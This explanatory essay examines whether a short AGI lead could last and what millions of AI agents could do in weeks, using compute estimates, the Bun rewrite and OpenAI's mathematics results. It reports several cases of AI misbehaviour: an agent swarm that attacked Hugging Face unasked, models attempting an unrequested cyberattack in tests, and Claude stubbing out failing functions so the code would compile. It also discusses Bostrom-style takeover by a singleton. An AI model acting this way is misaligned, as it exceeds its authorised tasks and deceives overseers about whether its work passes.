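# Would a Short Lead in AGI Last, and What Could Millions of AI Agents Do in Weeks?

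## What does the claim about a short AGI lead say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build it, and some people who run these companies or advise governments believe that whoever builds it first will have a permanent advantage over everyone else. The strongest version of this belief is that a lead of a few months would be enough.

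People who make this claim argue that a short lead could last because AI is software. A firm that trains an AI model with the skills of a brilliant engineer can run as many copies as it has chips for, around the clock. If the copies get through years of research before the nearest rival has its first system running, the rival may never be able to catch up.

Put like this, the argument sounds like a single thought. It is really four claims in a row:

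1. The first developer can run a very large number of agents.
2. Those agents achieve important things within weeks.
3. These gains widen the developer's lead, or at least keep it from closing.
4. Rivals cannot later reverse the result.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true, so two people who call themselves sceptics may disagree about most of them.

### How each step can fail

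An agent is one running copy of an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One model can run as many agents at once, so the number of agents can be very large. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz explains as millions of systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working at machine speed. Labour on this scale is naturally measured in worker-years. A worker-year is the work one person does in a year, or about 2,000 hours.

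But the number of agents depends on what each one costs to run. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) estimates that AlphaGo, the go-playing program of 2016, drew more than 164,000 watts during a match, compared with about 20 for its human opponent. Hardware has improved since then, and the figure is no guide to AGI. Still, the first AGI might be so expensive that its owner can afford to run only a few hundred copies. The rest of the claim could still hold, since a few hundred researchers that never tire might find a training method that no rival finds for years.

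Having enough agents does not guarantee results within weeks, because some steps are serial, meaning that they must wait for earlier ones and adding agents does not shorten them. For instance, nobody can report how many patients survived a year on a new drug until the year is over. Wu's example is nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in 1938. The first atomic bomb did not explode until July 16, 1945. If the most important goals also depend on long serial steps, a million agents will spend much of their time waiting. Their owner's lead could still grow and become more difficult to overturn over a decade, so the claim would be wrong about the weeks but perhaps about nothing else.

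If the agents do produce results quickly, whether the lead then grows depends partly on how one measures it. A clock-time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment. When progress speeds up for both sides, a constant three-month clock-time lead becomes a growing capability lead.

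People who believe the lead would widen usually expect an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. This growth may be superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises over time, whereas an economy that grows by 3 percent every year grows exponentially. Diffusion, the spread of a technology, can narrow the lead. A technology diffuses to rivals when they copy it, buy it, steal it or rediscover it, and to users when they adopt it. Only diffusion to rivals directly threatens the leader's edge. The agents might make a decade's worth of discoveries in a month, but the leader would lose its edge if a rival stole the files the month after. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the United States must win the race. He worries that China could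 steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and launch its own intelligence explosion.

Even if a lead is shrinking, the followers may not catch up, because a developer that expects to lose its lead in a month could use that month to do something permanent, such as disabling the other projects.

Three terms are relevant to whether the lead would be permanent, and people often confuse them although they differ considerably in strength. A first-mover advantage is any benefit of being first, and it may be temporary. A decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is one large enough to allow complete world domination, whether or not its holder uses it. A decisive economic advantage, a term from the research organisation RAND, falls between the two. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a newsletter essay by geopoliticsagi, explains it as a lead that economic feedback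 widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The essay argues that being ahead is not enough for this, and that the commanding technological leads of the past, such as Britain's in machinery, have always eroded. The first three steps of the claim could therefore hold and the conclusion still be false, if a developer ran its millions of agents, got its results in weeks, pulled further ahead for five years, and then ran into diminishing returns while everyone else caught up.

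If someone gives each of the four steps an illustrative 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the whole claim has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. Being confident in the whole claim therefore requires even more confidence in each step. The 24 percent is not the probability of lasting dominance, which might also arrive more slowly or from a single discovery.

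### Bostrom's argument

The modern form of the claim goes back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares the time gap between the leading project and the next with the duration of the "takeoff". The takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities.

Suppose one project begins the transition to superintelligence three months before its rival. If takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader has superintelligence about eleven weeks before the rival even starts. If takeoff lasts three years, the two projects are in transition together for 33 of the leader's 36 months, and other projects may well have joined them. (These figures are illustrations, not Bostrom's.) On this argument, the same three-month lead is overwhelming or slight depending on how fast the transition goes.

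Bostrom gives further reasons why a leader that has completed the transition might stay ahead, and Wu repeats them. Large human organisations waste effort because their members have their own interests, and members sometimes take secrets to competitors. The parts of an AI system could all share one goal, so the system could expand without this waste and with fewer leaks. Even a rival that watched the leader closely would need time to switch to the better method. Restraints such as confusion, caution and trouble coordinating have kept powerful human groups from seizing everything, but they might restrain an AI much less. The result would be what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

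The part about loyalty was tested in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success while attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. The agents did cooperate, much as Bostrom's argument supposes, but they were not doing what their developer wanted. The incident gives some support to the idea that an AI system could act as a unit, but rather less to the idea that the company that builds it would gain the advantage.

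Wu objects to other steps in the argument. Takeoff may be slow enough for competitors to have breakthroughs of their own. A system just short of superintelligence might be able to resist one just past that threshold. The leader may not know that some competitors exist, and could hardly disable them if so. Wu also holds that a rival needs less time to build something that blocks domination than the leader needs to dominate. This last point would matter a great deal if it were generally true, but the dissertation offers little support for it beyond the nuclear case. The objections show that a single winner is not certain, which is all Wu sets out to prove, but they don't settle how long takeoff would last.

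Bostrom's definition covers only the power to dominate, not the use of that power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) allows that a liberal democracy with a decisive strategic advantage might largely leave other states alone, or might use the advantage to spread its own form of government. But rivals have to react before they know which it will do. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act, and so provoke the conflict the lead was supposed to prevent.

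Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could decide a war, and he finds it plausible that a lead of only months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He also writes that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a comfortable lead leaves room to slow down at dangerous moments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, and they note that without it the losers "may catch up in time". They doubt this even though they define AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, a stronger definition than usual.

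### Whose lead?

Bostrom wrote about leads held by projects, while much of the later debate is about leads held by countries. Either kind of lead can change without the other. Karpf described a company's lead in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observing in September 2026 that Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown, was winning the race among AI companies. Anthropic describes a lead held by a group of countries when it writes that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should avoid squandering it.

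If Anthropic alone paused, it would lose its place to OpenAI or Google, and the United States would be about as far ahead of China as before. If every American company slowed down equally, their order would stay the same, but the national lead would probably shrink. An argument that a company would lose too much by pausing therefore does not show that its country would, or vice versa.

A lead in AI can also mean different things. Bauschard points out that one country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while another uses AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks the difference that counts is one that changes what one side can do to the other. A commentary from the Lowy Institute similarly objects to the word "race", which implies a finish line and a decisive edge for whoever crosses it. Neither point refutes the claim about a short lead, but because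 of them, its defenders need to name the capability that would be decisive.

### Decisions that already depend on the answer

Governments and companies have already acted on this claim. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

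Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy around its competitors' behaviour. Under its earlier policy, the company would stop training once AI reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, a rule Semafor calls a binary trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, dropped that promise. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen. The company would still consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models had robust safeguards, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*.

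GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions a second motive besides fear of losing the lead. Under the old rules, a company that declared a dangerous capability might have had to pause, which gave it a reason not to declare one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps the reasoning about losing the lead and the same commitments that depend on competitors. It also keeps a threshold for AI that automates research in fields, including AI research, where fast progress could upset the global balance of power.

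In September Amodei went further and asked the whole industry to slow down. He thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and he wants to gain that time without giving up the American lead. Bauschard reports Amodei's condition that companies in democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because beyond that point the Chinese projects could pull ahead. The size of the lead therefore limits the extra time available for safety work. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei hopes to lengthen the lead over three to five years through tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft. President Trump opposed any slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

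In November, Amodei (2026) turned the appeal into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion. He writes that Anthropic has several times given up substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. He does not propose giving up any of the national lead, and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

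ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind, which is too short a lead to cover an extra year, let alone two. But it also estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely, and concludes that Chinese developers would have less to learn from if the United States slowed down. On that view, the United States could slow down by itself and probably stay ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion from hardware, arguing that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, and that a few months of research are a poor measure of it.

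## How many agents could a leading developer run, and how much work is that?

Published estimates suggest that a leading developer could run several million agents at once by the end of 2027. The estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, mostly because nobody knows how much computing power an agent as skilled as a good researcher would need.

### Why the training computers can run so many copies

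Developers train a model by having it process text and adjusting its weights as it goes. They measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion of them. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run another copy. Each copy produces perhaps a few dozen tokens a second, so it needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware used for training.

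The computation used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens could run roughly 36,000 copies of it for a year. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model does, so training on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much as generating 45 trillion. A copy that generates 40 tokens a second continuously produces about 1.26 billion tokens a year.

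The number of copies that can run at the same time follows from a simple formula:

**number of copies = available computing power ÷ computing power one copy needs at the chosen speed**

*We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, a 2024 forum post, applies this formula to the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. Meta trained it on about 24,000 chips. One chip can produce about 2,000 tokens a second in total, and the post assumes that each copy needs 40. Each chip can then serve 50 copies, and the whole cluster can serve 1.2 million. (Running that many copies for 11 days would use about as much computation as the training did, which is why this figure is so much larger than 36,000.)

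"Compute overhang" means that the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody works out how to build the first one. The post's weakest step is extrapolating from Llama 3 to AGI by assuming that the ratio between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it will stay about the same. An AGI might have to reason at length before it does anything useful, so each copy would need more compute. But one commenter points out that developers usually train larger models on more data, which raises training compute relative to running compute and allows more copies.

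### More copies or faster copies

The formula includes a chosen speed because a developer can use the same hardware to run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. The cluster in the 2024 post produces 48 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second or 120,000 copies at 400.

In practice, running copies faster requires giving up more than this. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and all the copies it is serving can share a single reading. If it serves fewer copies, each gets its next token sooner, but the chip produces fewer tokens per reading, so its total output falls. Specialised chips reduce this problem. The 2024 post cites the GroqChip, which runs a single copy of a model of this size at 300 tokens a second.

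A count of agents therefore means little without the speed at which each one runs. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a benchmark that counts how many coding agents a system can serve while each still receives tokens at a required rate.

### Estimates from 2022 to 2026

Holden Karnofsky made one of the largest estimates. He wrote in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, that the computing power used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. He used figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the system would arrive around 2036 and could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. His estimate is roughly ten thousand times the 36,000 calculated above for Llama 3, because he expected a far larger training run. He notes that a later arrival date would make the number larger, so by the same logic there would be fewer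 copies if AGI arrived in the next few years.

Amodei's "country of geniuses" comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In the passage that *Counting AGIs* quotes, he expects the resources used to train a model to be enough to run "millions of instances" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, given the clusters projected for about 2027. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 as part of a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, projects that a leading company will run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using only 6 percent of its computing power. This forecast depends on large gains in efficiency before then.

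All three are forecasts about systems that did not exist. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI tried to estimate what OpenAI could already do. Its *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* starts with GPT-5's estimated output of about 19 trillion tokens a day, then estimates how many tokens equal a day of human work.

Epoch AI estimates the equivalent number of human workers in two ways. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. The second method uses software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. On these, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI arrives at 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence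 interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives about 100,000.

The estimate applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so it doesn't mean that GPT-5 could replace 7 million people. It does show that the hardware for a very large workforce was already in place in 2025, and that the uncertainty is enormous even for a model and chips that already exist.

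The most recent estimate covers the whole world's hardware. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, project how much high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits chip production, manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. They calculate how many chips that memory could supply and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run. The result, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents running at once on today's most capable models. Because agents can work nights and weekends, Li and Bye estimate that they could work as many hours per week as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

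No single developer will own all these chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A developer that had a tenth of the new hardware and used it only to run agents could run about 3 to 17 million on the best current models. Amodei's figure of "millions of instances" therefore looks reasonable. Li and Bye compare only working hours, so the claim that each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed needs separate evidence.

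### What three million agents could do in 28 days

Suppose a developer runs three million agents at ten times human speed, day and night, for 28 days. Each agent runs for 28 × 24 = 672 hours and does 6,720 hours of human work. At 2,000 hours per worker-year, that is about 3.4 worker-years per agent, or about 10 million worker-years for all three million.

This is as much labour as 10 million people supply in a year, but the agents do it in parallel, and none completes more than 3.4 worker-years of consecutive work. A project with ten worker-years of serial steps would take agents at this speed at least 83 days.

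Fewer, faster agents can supply the same total while getting further through a sequence of steps:

| Agents | Speed relative to a human | Total work in 28 days | Consecutive work per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1× | 10 million worker-years | 0.34 worker-years |
| 3 million | 10× | 10 million worker-years | 3.4 worker-years |
| 300,000 | 100× | 10 million worker-years | 34 worker-years |

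The table doesn't count the extra hardware that faster agents need, so the last row would take more hardware than the first. A developer might still prefer the faster agents. Thirty million agents at human speed would be good at testing millions of separate ideas, but none of them could finish in 28 days a line of thought that takes a person six months. AI 2027 forecasts a million copies at 50 times human speed, which would supply about 17 million worker-years in 28 days, with each copy doing about 17 years of work in sequence.

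Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of seven million digital workers, each doing eight hours' work a day, implies about 780,000 worker-years in 28 days, less than a tenth of the total in the example. How much this labour could accomplish depends on the tasks and on how well agents can divide them.

### What lowers the number

Long reasoning reduces both the number of agents and their speed. At the 40 tokens a second that the 2024 post assumes, an agent writes 144,000 tokens an hour. If it used as many tokens as GPT-5 did on METR's tasks, it would take between about 40 minutes and seven hours to do an hour of human work. To work at ten times human speed, it would have to produce roughly 280 to 2,800 tokens a second. A cluster that could serve 1.2 million copies at 40 tokens a second could serve at most about 170,000 at those speeds, even if faster generation took no extra compute per token.

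Efficiency gains offset some of this. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. But a developer trying to stay ahead will want its newest model, which may be much more expensive to run than last year's. It may also want some agents to think much harder than others, which would improve their decisions but leave less computing power for running other copies. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on companies staffed entirely by AI, suggests that Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year running an AI version of its chief executive, because a single good decision could be worth billions.

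Memory also limits how many agents a developer can run, because each agent has to keep its context, the record of what it has read and done so far, available while it works. Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks of AI systems, notes that coding agents go through hundreds of turns and routinely carry more than 100,000 tokens of context. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, more than 85 percent of agents' tokens came from stored context, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Reusing stored context takes far less computation than processing it again, but storing it takes up memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) explains that memory can fill up while much of a chip's calculating power sits unused. The "computing power" in the formula therefore has to include memory as well as calculations per second.

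Newer chips help a great deal, but estimates of how much vary. In NVIDIA's own results, which Wccftech reports, a GB300 chip serves 57.5 agents at once and the older H200 only 1.4, a ratio of about 41. Epoch AI's index puts the ratio at 8, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), and in a test with one model the GB300 delivered only about half the throughput that the index predicted. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* that analysts expect manufacturers to meet only about 60 percent of demand for it by the end of 2027.

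Even a developer with plenty of chips has other uses for them, most obviously serving paying customers. Li and Bye calculate that serving customers with a fifth of the hardware in their estimate would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. At those prices, a tenth of the hardware would bring in roughly $100 to $200 billion over 28 days. A developer that used that tenth for its own research would give up this revenue, provided that enough customers wanted to buy the capacity. It might accept the loss if it believed that a permanent advantage was at stake, but its investors would have to believe it too.

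Agents that invent new training methods also need computing power to test them. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 44 percent of its computing power to run models in 2025 and the rest for training and experiments. The AI 2027 forecast gives its research agents only 6 percent of computing power. A developer that could run 3 to 17 million agents on all its chips could run about 200,000 to one million on 6 percent of them. The smaller range is probably a better guide to how many agents would be doing AI research.

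### How many agents are running now?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in a post on measuring the pace of AI development that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on its main internal research platform, 1 percent of the three million in the example. If they ran continuously at human speed, they would do about 10,000 worker-years of work in 28 days, a thousandth of the example's total.

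Thirty thousand agents is still a lot of labour for one company. Working nonstop, they would put in as many hours as about 126,000 full-time employees. By Epoch AI's rough count in 2025, all the leading AI developers together had around 10,000 staff. This comparison covers only hours, and current agents cannot do everything those employees do. Anthropic could also run more than 30,000 agents, since the figure covers one internal platform and leaves out the agents its customers use.

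The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the number of agents on Anthropic's platform grew at that rate, it would reach three million in about three years. The company could reach that number much sooner by reassigning chips that serve its customers.

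## What could millions of agents finish in weeks using only computers?

Millions of agents could probably finish in weeks many computer projects that would take a team of people a year, if the work can be split into parts and a machine can check the result. Much smaller groups have already done similar work. In 2026, 64 agents translated a large program into another programming language in 11 days, and about 10,000 agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics in less than four days. But some steps have to be done one after another and others depend on people, and adding agents does little to speed up either kind.

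### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, shows how far the 10 million worker-years that three million fast agents could supply in 28 days would shorten a single project. If agents speed up a share p of the project by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

**new time = old time × (1 − p + p ÷ s)**

If agents can speed up 95 percent of a year-long project without limit, the other 5 percent still takes about 18 days. If they can speed up only half, the project takes six months however many agents work on it.

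| Share that agents can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 201 days | 184 days | 183 days |
| 90% | 69 days | 40 days | 37 days |
| 95% | 53 days | 22 days | 18 days |
| 99% | 40 days | 7 days | 4 days |

Even with no limit on their speed, agents could finish a year-long project in 28 days only if they could speed up at least 92 percent of it.

If what remains is serial thinking, faster agents can still shorten it. At ten times human speed, 18 days of thinking takes less than two. But some of that time may be spent waiting for a test to run, a person to decide or a customer to respond, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait.

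The law applies to one project at a time, so a developer may find it much easier to finish thousands of projects in a month than one very long one.

### Software

*What fully automated firms will look like* describes a Google with a million AI software engineers, all with the skill and judgement of its best people. The company could also copy an effective small team and assign the copies to a thousand projects. The essay's author is only 25 percent sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

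*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a far smaller, well-documented case. Sumner used agents to translate Bun, a tool he created for building and running JavaScript programs, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code, and memory errors kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust catches many such errors before a program runs.

Sumner spent about three hours working out with Anthropic's Claude how to translate the patterns in the code, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. About 50 workflows (automated loops of tasks) then ran over 11 days, with about 64 agents working at a time. In a typical loop, one agent wrote code, two looked for mistakes and a fourth corrected them. Sumner, the one engineer in charge, watched the output and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At the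 end, the new version passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's prices.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the agents finished the project about 33 times faster than people would have, because they worked in parallel and never stopped. Sixty-four agents running day and night for 11 days put in about 16,900 hours, whereas three people put in about 6,000 hours in a year. Each hour of an agent's time therefore replaced only about 20 minutes of a person's, partly because half the agents were reviewing. The figure of 10 million worker-years assumes that agents work at ten times human speed, which is about 30 times the speed these agents achieved.

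Writing the code took only a small part of the 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the translation at about two days, after which none of the new code worked yet. The agents then had to clear about 16,000 compiler errors, get the program to start, and get it through the tests. At first 972 test files failed, and it took two more days to reduce that to 23. A million agents might have written the code in minutes, but each stage could start only after the previous one finished, and compiling and testing also took time. Sumner also could not give each agent its own copy of the code, because the machine would have run out of disk space.

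The Bun rewrite also suited agents unusually well. Unlike a team building a new product, the agents had an old program to match and an existing test suite with more than a million checks that worked for either language.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in telling a success story. Outsiders can confirm parts of his account, though. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of the tool.

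### Mathematics

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and agents can work on different open problems in parallel. Software can also check many of the results. Lean, for example, is a programming language for writing proofs that software can check step by step.

In September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question is whether the equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts out smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents showed that the equations can break down in this way, 88 hours after the first agents started. Producing and checking a Lean version of the proof took another 17 hours. The company put the cost in the "millions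 of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

OpenAI's staff steered this work. They asked some groups of agents for a proof and others for a disproof. Nearly 100 agents first solved a similar problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. When the staff saw this, they moved agents from the other prize problems and gave them the result. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model partway through.

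If all 10,000 agents ran for the whole 88 hours, they put in 440 worker-years. Three million agents running at the same speed for 28 days could make about 2,300 efforts of that size. Mathematics has far fewer than 2,300 problems as famous as this one, so a developer would soon have to turn to less famous problems or assign many groups of agents to the same problem.

Most of OpenAI's other results did not need a group of agents. In October, the company released 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results with its announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an unreleased model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math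 results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. Because such agents work alone and have nothing to coordinate, a developer with three million of them could put 750 on each of the 4,000 problems at the same time.

Mathematicians do not yet know how many of these results are right. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error the day after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). It also revised 14 others, and about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises people not to treat claims that a single agent solved a problem from one prompt as verified until outsiders can use the model and repeat the result. His objection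 is about how the model found the proofs, not whether they are correct, which Lean can often settle.

Some outside evidence comes from Epoch AI's list of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them as the most difficult and interesting of those still open in August 2026. By October 29, 17 of them had solutions, many from OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

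In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI gave five models $300 and 72 hours for each of 68 problems and accepted only proofs or disproofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five at a total cost of more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successful attempts cost $47 to $1,384 each, so nearly all the money was spent on failed attempts.

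OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of ten results that it published in August. Willison (2026) points out that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Nobody knew in advance which attempts would succeed, so the cost of the results should include the failed attempts.

Extra labour may help most on problems where somebody has already found a route to a solution. In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first half of another prize problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten says he believes ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He sees no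 such starting point for the second half and guesses that a solution is far off. If Witten is right, millions of agents could complete many stalled research programmes within weeks. Progress on problems without a known route would depend more on how good the best agent is than on how many agents there are.

### Computer security

Many agents can search for security flaws at the same time, each examining a different program or a different part of one. According to Willison, Anthropic used about $100,000 worth of Claude Mythos Preview tokens to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects data. A developer with $1 billion to spend could pay for 10,000 searches of that size, though the later ones would probably find less.

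Agents are less reliable when a task has many steps that depend on each other. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, in simulated tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off completed a complex attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the models to carry out this attack, so the figures depend on both how often they tried and how often they succeeded.

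Repairing flaws is harder to finish in weeks than finding them. Agents can write a fix quickly, but the owners of the affected systems must test and install it, and many will be slow. A month of searching could therefore produce a backlog of known, unrepaired flaws, which matters for defence and for any military use.

### Analysis

Analysis here means work such as planning a strategy, interpreting data or judging which research questions are worth asking. The AI chief executive in *What fully automated firms will look like* simulates three years of a market and evaluates 1,000 strategies in five minutes. Agents could no doubt produce 1,000 strategies, but finding the best one is much harder because the simulations may all contain the same mistaken assumption. The essay acknowledges that a company's internal planning needs a slower outside check, which a market provides through profits and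 losses.

There is little evidence about groups of agents doing open-ended analysis, and it gives less reason for confidence than the mathematics does. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model than those behind the autumn's mathematics, but they failed at the part of the work that no test suite could check.

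### Coordination and shared errors

The essay on automated firms predicts "approximately no miscommunication", because copies of a model could exchange their internal representations directly. The agents that translated Bun could not do this. About two minutes after Sumner started them on all the files, they began undoing each other's work. He banned the commands responsible and split the agents into four groups of 16, each with its own copy of the code.

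The problem is harder for larger groups because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. There are 2,016 pairs among 64 agents, about 50 million among 10,000, and about 4.5 trillion among three million. OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, far too few for every pair to exchange one directly. Posting messages for everyone to read doesn't solve this. If three million agents each posted one 100-token message, every agent would have 300 million tokens to read, about 3,000 times as much as coding agents routinely have in context.

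A very large group therefore has to divide into smaller ones and pass only summaries between them, much as a company does. This can work. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate. But the agents have to spend some of their time reading and summarising, and a summary may leave out an idea that another group needed.

Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one agent has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 percent (1 − 0.99^100), but it stays close to 1 percent if the copies almost always succeed or fail together.

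Epoch AI's repeated attempts on the Erdős problems fall between these extremes. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. On three others, it succeeded in only four of ten attempts, so trying again clearly helped. All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed, so running more copies of the same model made no difference there.

The Bun project had a different kind of shared error. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. He added one rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within a few hours. A correction can reach every copy at once, just as a mistake can, which is hardly true of a company with thousands of human employees.

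The reviewing agents saw only the code changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs this way, but they and the tests missed 19 known faults, most of them in code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. Sumner's team has since fixed all 19. Human reviewers might well have missed these too, but a review by a copy of the model that wrote the code is worth less than one by a reviewer with different training.

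### Checking the work

Agents can already produce more than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that await approval. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match.

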